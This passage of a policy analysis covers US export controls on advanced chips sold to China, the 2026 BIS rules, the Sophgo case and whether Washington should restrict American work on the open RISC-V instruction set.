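Until January 2026, BIS normally refused applications to send chips like these to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that policy with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. BIS left the 4,800 threshold in place, so exporters still need a licence, but it is easier to get.

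Blackhole fits comfortably under both limits, since even the faster cards read memory at only 512 GB per second. The conditions would be harder for Tenstorrent to meet:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exports to China must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- The total TPP shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for the same product.
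- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely, and keep out military users.

The new policy covers only direct exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence if the chips would reach China through a third country or go to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that sales to such subsidiaries need a licence wherever the subsidiaries are. Some exporters had been unsure because BIS had stopped enforcing a broader worldwide requirement a year earlier.

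BIS tightened the rules again on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Exporting the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand also requires a licence, except to qualifying American-owned customers. A Chinese firm that rents Blackhole chips in Singapore would therefore face the same controls as one that rents Nvidia chips there.

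### Factories, memory and the Sophgo case

A Chinese company can use RISC-V freely and license a XuanTie core from Alibaba without American permission. It still needs a factory to make the chip, and the most advanced factories depend on American technology. BIS requires manufacturers to presume that a logic chip made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below is a data-centre accelerator under 3A090.a, whatever its designer says about its speed. But an approved or "authorised" designer can overcome the presumption with a datasheet. Authorised designers must be based in Taiwan or certain other countries and have no Chinese parent.

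For other designers, the 2025 rule depended on the transistor count. The manufacturer could certify that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors if it packaged the chip outside China, or an approved packaging company could certify the count. On a process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a chip reaches that limit at 300 square millimetres. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, according to Morrison Foerster. A Chinese server processor with a TPP of 85 can therefore face the same presumption as an AI accelerator, because the manufacturer cannot rely on the designer's statement of the score alone.

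Chinese factories are the alternative, but they have trouble buying advanced equipment. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues argue that American and allied controls on this equipment prevent Huawei from making AI chips at scale. They oppose selling Nvidia chips to China, and a Chinese shortage helps their case, but the bottleneck they describe would affect a RISC-V chip in the same way.

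The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that supply data to most large accelerators. BIS requires a licence to send China memory that delivers more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre, so a 100-square-millimetre stack could deliver at most 200 GB per second without a licence. China's access to chip design software is also vulnerable. In May 2025 BIS told the three main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed licences to sell to China, but it withdrew the restriction about six weeks later.

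The controls on manufacturing affected Sophgo. In October 2024, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped supplying Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo was found to match one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019. This is BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

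The listing restricts what suppliers may send to Sophgo, including many foreign products made with American technology. It does not stop others from buying Sophgo's chips or writing software for them. Nassyr and colleagues date the SG2044's release to February 2025, a month after the listing. The main version of Linux added support for it that summer, and researchers in Edinburgh and Jülich later tested it. Sophgo also kept its access to the published RISC-V standard.

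## Should the United States restrict work on an open instruction set?

Since 2023, members of Congress have asked for limits on American work on RISC-V. Their case depends on four claims: that RISC-V frees China from licences Washington could withhold, that American contributions help Chinese companies, that the law offers a workable way to stop this, and that the benefit of doing so would outweigh the harm.

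### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 chip bills

In October 2023 Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Standard, that Senators Marco Rubio and Mark Warner and two House committee chairmen wanted the Biden administration to act on RISC-V. One of the chairmen, Mike Gallagher, wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before working with any Chinese organisation on RISC-V. The other, Michael McCaul, said he would pursue legislation if BIS did nothing.

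In November, 18 lawmakers asked the Commerce Secretary in a letter to require the licence (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). They wanted the requirement to cover "RISC-V technology, or other instruction set architecture", so it could have applied to work on any instruction set.

The Commerce Department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and whether its existing powers could address them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US reviews risks of China's use of RISC-V chip technology*, another Reuters story. The department also warned that it had to avoid harming American companies in international RISC-V groups. There is no sign that the review led to a published conclusion or a rule. In July 2024, BIS eased its controls by widening an exemption for work on technical standards.

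Warner tried again in September 2025. In a letter to the head of BIS, he suggested treating some American contributions to open projects as deemed exports and asked for guidance for companies that take part in such projects (Warner, 2025).

The main proposals of 2026 concern chips and the machines that make them. Three bills were due to join the Senate's annual defence bill in July, according to *Tech* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in exports of AI chips, the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips abroad. BIS's November rule deals with chips and data centres (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). That month the Democrats, who were preparing to take control of Congress, called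 for more oversight, also on chips and data centres (MLex, *Nvidia scandal sparks renewed push for AI chip export controls*).

Banks signed the 2023 letter as a House member and is now one of the senators leading the push for the chip bills. John Moolenaar, another signatory, chairs the House committee and praised the November rule. Their recent efforts have focused on other measures, though neither has necessarily changed his mind about RISC-V.

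### What export law can reach

BIS's regulations cover technical information as well as goods, so sharing a document or having a conversation can count as an export. But *§ 734.7 Published*, in the official online text of the regulations (eCFR), excludes unclassified technology once anyone can obtain it and pass it on freely. Posting it on a public website is enough, so the RISC-V specifications clearly qualify.

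A separate exclusion covers standards still being written. BIS's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) sets two conditions. The participants must be working on a published standard or one they intend to publish, and the information must be low-level, which mostly means that it isn't on BIS's control list or is there only for anti-terrorism reasons. Some encryption technology also qualifies. If the work meets both conditions, the exclusion applies even when a participant is on the Entity List.

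Export rules also cover sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, showing the technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a Chinese citizen reads a controlled chip design in a California office, that counts as an export to China.

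BIS can also restrict what "US persons" do, including American citizens working abroad. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required them to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain advanced chips in China. This power covers the help itself, so it can apply even when no controlled item changes hands.

The rules would treat an American engineer's dealings with a Huawei engineer roughly as follows:

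| What the American does | Licence needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the approved RISC-V specification | No | It is published |
| Discusses a draft instruction in a working group | Normally no | The standards exclusion covers low-level technology meant for publication |
| Shares the secret circuit design of a controlled AI chip | Yes | The design is neither public nor low-level |
| Helps develop certain advanced chips in China | Yes | The limits on US persons cover the help |

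The second row is the least certain because a detailed discussion of a draft could involve controlled technology. CSET notes that the controls cover chip architectures only in narrow circumstances.

RISC-V International is based in Switzerland, which further limits what the US government can do. According to CSET, BIS can't stop the organisation from publishing standards or Chinese companies from helping to write them. BIS's only clear option is to restrict the American participants.

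### Does RISC-V free China from American licences?

Arm and x86 have owners, and governments can order those owners not to deal with a customer. The 2023 signatories objected that RISC-V lets China develop advanced chips without needing permission. Warner made the same point in 2025, writing that BIS could withhold licences for American or British instruction sets. Both are right that RISC-V requires no such permission, which is one reason Chinese companies like it.

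CSET objects that export controls mainly target AI chips, whose designers typically use in-house instruction sets, so licences for Arm or x86 are not the main obstacle to building a rival to Nvidia's chips. It concludes that RISC-V "doesn't present a threat, yet". The lawmakers cited Biren, a Chinese AI chip company on the Entity List that was reportedly working with RISC-V, but did not say what Biren used it for. If Biren used it for control cores, it could have used another small core instead.

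They also wrote that China reportedly accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022. That shows how widely Chinese companies use RISC-V, but a cheap controller counts as much as a server processor in that total.

CSET expects general-purpose processors to cross the export-control thresholds eventually, since BIS does not intend to loosen them. Some Intel processors had already come close. Once processors cross the thresholds, an open instruction set would help China design ones that it could no longer buy.

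But restricting Americans now would not restore Washington's power to withhold a licence. Chinese companies already have the base instruction set and the vector extension, and can use them indefinitely. A restriction could affect only later additions that depended on Americans.

### Do American contributions help Chinese companies?

The 2023 signatories wrote that much of RISC-V International's work reportedly involved American engineers, and that membership gave Chinese companies access to those engineers' expertise. *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counters that companies do not have to share confidential information to write the standard, because they use that information only when they build their own cores.

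That is a better answer to the worry about leaked designs than to the worry about know-how. An engineer who explains why a proposed instruction would slow down a processor teaches something useful without showing anyone a circuit. Chinese companies surely learn from such discussions, as American companies do from Chinese engineers. But the discussions produce a public document, which Chinese companies outside the working group can also use.

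Warner is also concerned about who runs RISC-V International. He wrote that Chinese firms represented "nearly half" of its board, including two on the Entity List, Huawei and Phytium. Both companies had directors on the list that the organisation displayed in November 2026, but only six of the 22 directors, or 27%, came from Chinese organisations. The other four were from ESWIN, Stream Computing, the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip and the RIOS Laboratory. At least eight directors came from American companies.

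The board may have been different when Warner wrote, but the candidates' statements in RISC-V International's *2026 Board of Directors Elections* (2026) suggest that the same five people, none of whom represents a Chinese organisation, held the elected seats in 2025. If the board was the same size, Chinese organisations would have needed about ten of the 17 appointed seats to hold nearly half the board. Two candidates from Chinese organisations stood for elected seats in 2026, and neither is on the November list.

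Six directors voting together could still block a change to the internal regulations, which requires four fifths of the board, or 18 of 22 votes. The Americans could do the same, but neither group has enough votes to change the regulations alone.

Chinese participants also have influence in the technical work. David Chen of Stream Computing is vice chair of the group on AI and machine learning, and according to his official biography, he helped set up the group working on the Attached Matrix Extension. Other Chinese members have been less active. RISC-V International's *2026-05-06 TSC Meeting* (2026) shows that three members of the technical steering committee were about to go on probation for not voting enough. Two of them, Sanechips and the Institute of Computing Technology, are Chinese, and the third, Synopsys, is American.

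Warner is therefore right that Entity List companies help govern the standard, but the makeup of the current board does not suggest that China is close to controlling it. According to a presentation by RISC-V International's Moore (2026), about a third of its members are in Asia as a whole, and the rest are split evenly between Europe and the Americas.

### Is there a workable legal lever?

Senator Mark Warner wants BIS to consider using its deemed-export authority when American companies contribute to projects in which Entity List companies hold governance roles. In his office's *Warner Pushes Trump Administration to Address U.S. Companies Enabling PRC Technology Advances* (2025), he encourages BIS to keep most open-source technology outside its rules. His target is corporate membership organisations that he thinks are open source in name only and resemble "economic cartels".

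A deemed export has to involve technology that the regulations already cover. They don't cover published specifications or most work on drafts, regardless of who sits on the board. The deemed-export rule also applies only to releases inside the United States, so if an American company sends controlled technology to Huawei in Shenzhen, that is an ordinary export.

BIS has also rejected the distinction between true open source and membership organisations, at least for deciding what counts as published. In response to the 2022 rule, a standards body asked whether its standards counted as published if readers had to join and pay dues. BIS replied that cost and membership don't matter, provided any interested member of the public can pay and join. Companies can join RISC-V International on those terms.

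BIS could change its own rules. It has already made exceptions to the exclusion for published technology, covering some encryption software and computer files for making gun parts. It issued the 2024 standards rule without the usual advance notice, which export rules don't require, and it could narrow the standards exclusion the same way. But that would create a new control on standards work, going well beyond applying an existing power to a neglected case. Warner himself told Reuters in 2023 that he feared export-control laws were not equipped to deal with open-source technology.

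The licence that Gallagher wanted has a better legal basis, because the limits on US persons apply to help as well as to secret information. Kevin Wolf, a lawyer and former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that regulating open discussion of technology is rarer than regulating products, but not impossible, and that existing chip rules could provide a framework. But BIS tied its existing limits on chip work to activities that could support weapons of mass destruction, so it would have to explain how helping to write a public list of instructions could support them.

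A third approach would be to add more Chinese contributors to the Entity List. A consultant named Baums raised this possibility in Export Compliance Daily's *Expect US Export Control Crackdown on Open Source Tech, Consultant Says* (2025) and compared it to the treatment of Huawei. However, Huawei and Phytium are already on the list and still have seats on the board. Listing a company restricts its supplies, but the 2024 rule still lets Americans work with it on standards.

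### Would the benefit exceed the cost?

Supporters of restriction believe the United States will lose its leadership if it does nothing. Rubio warned that China would one day surpass the United States in chip design unless export controls covered open-source architecture. The November 2023 signatories wanted the United States to build an open-source community with its allies while keeping China from benefiting. It's hard to see how a standard could be open to everyone else and closed to China, since any reader could pass it on.

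The best evidence about the drawbacks of a restriction comes from telecommunications. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, but it did not intend to drive American companies out of standards bodies. Six days later it issued a temporary licence that let them keep working on 5G standards alongside Huawei. In June 2020 it replaced this licence with an exemption for sharing low-level technology with Huawei in formally defined standards organisations.

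Even so, according to BIS, American companies stopped sharing information in some standards bodies because other Entity List organisations were present, and the bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. BIS extended the exemption to many other listed organisations in September 2022, but not to more than 400 that it had listed under different provisions. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed organisation might attend. BIS removed qualifying standards work from the regulations in July 2024, five years after listing Huawei.

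Much of this evidence comes from organisations that wanted looser rules. BIS received only nine relevant comments on the 2022 version, and it did not measure how much influence the United States had lost. Still, BIS concluded that the security threat from losing American influence "far outweighs" the risk of sharing low-level technology, and it has no obvious interest in exaggerating the harm done by its own controls.

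Requiring an export licence for RISC-V work could do more damage than the Huawei listing because it would target standards work directly. Supporters can answer that a licence requirement is not a ban and would show the government what Americans were sharing. But members get only two weeks to review a stable draft, so an American engineer would miss the review if BIS took longer than that to approve a licence.

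Restricting American work on RISC-V would probably bring little benefit. CSET thinks RISC-V International would probably carry on without American companies, and that it is unclear whether their absence would hold Chinese designers back much. The matrix extensions, the additions most relevant to AI, already have important contributors outside the United States. Alibaba's T-Head has published a version of one proposal, and Philipp Tomsich, who runs an engineering company in Vienna, says he wrote another. If American companies withdrew, they would leave more of that work to these contributors.

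CSET also warns that start-ups might move abroad to escape the rules, while larger companies might return to proprietary instruction sets and become less competitive. CSIS adds that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and DARPA already use RISC-V in projects.

Industry executives have replied more emphatically. Jack Kang of SiFive told Reuters that a restriction "would be like banning us from working on the internet". According to Tom's Hardware's *RISC-V Responds to U.S. Lawmakers*, Calista Redmond, then chief executive of RISC-V International, said the standard was "not controlled by any single company or country" and compared it to Ethernet and USB. Both had an obvious interest in preventing restrictions. Redmond's comparison shows why open standards are useful, but the lawmakers object that RISC-V is useful to China as well.

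### Paying for American participation instead

CSET suggests that the government support RISC-V rather than control it. CSET does not take for granted that the standard will help Chinese designers overtake American ones, but if it does, encouraging American companies to use it would reduce the gap. Helping those companies take part in standards work would also make it harder for China to steer the standard or introduce security weaknesses. CSIS describes a similar option, which includes investing in training for standards work. In *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, the hardware designer Andrew Huang asked President Biden not to restrict RISC-V technology and argued that investing in American RISC-V companies would produce a competitor to Arm.

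Some of this money would also help China, because anyone, including Huawei, can use a better specification or compiler for free. The benefits of funding American cores and chips are easier to keep in the United States, because companies can keep those designs secret and BIS can control exports of the fast ones. Neither CSET nor CSIS estimates what such a programme would cost or how many more American companies would adopt RISC-V because of it.

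Under the opposite strategy, the government would keep American companies out of RISC-V and try to make it less competitive with Intel and Arm. CSIS also mentions subsidies or tax credits for American chip designers as part of this strategy. These would pay companies to give up an option many of them want.

Warner's request for guidance fits more easily with continued participation. BIS could tell companies, without a new restriction, which discussions the standards exclusion covers and when an engineer's explanation of a draft becomes controlled chip technology. Clearer rules might prevent some of the caution that kept American companies out of meetings after 2019.
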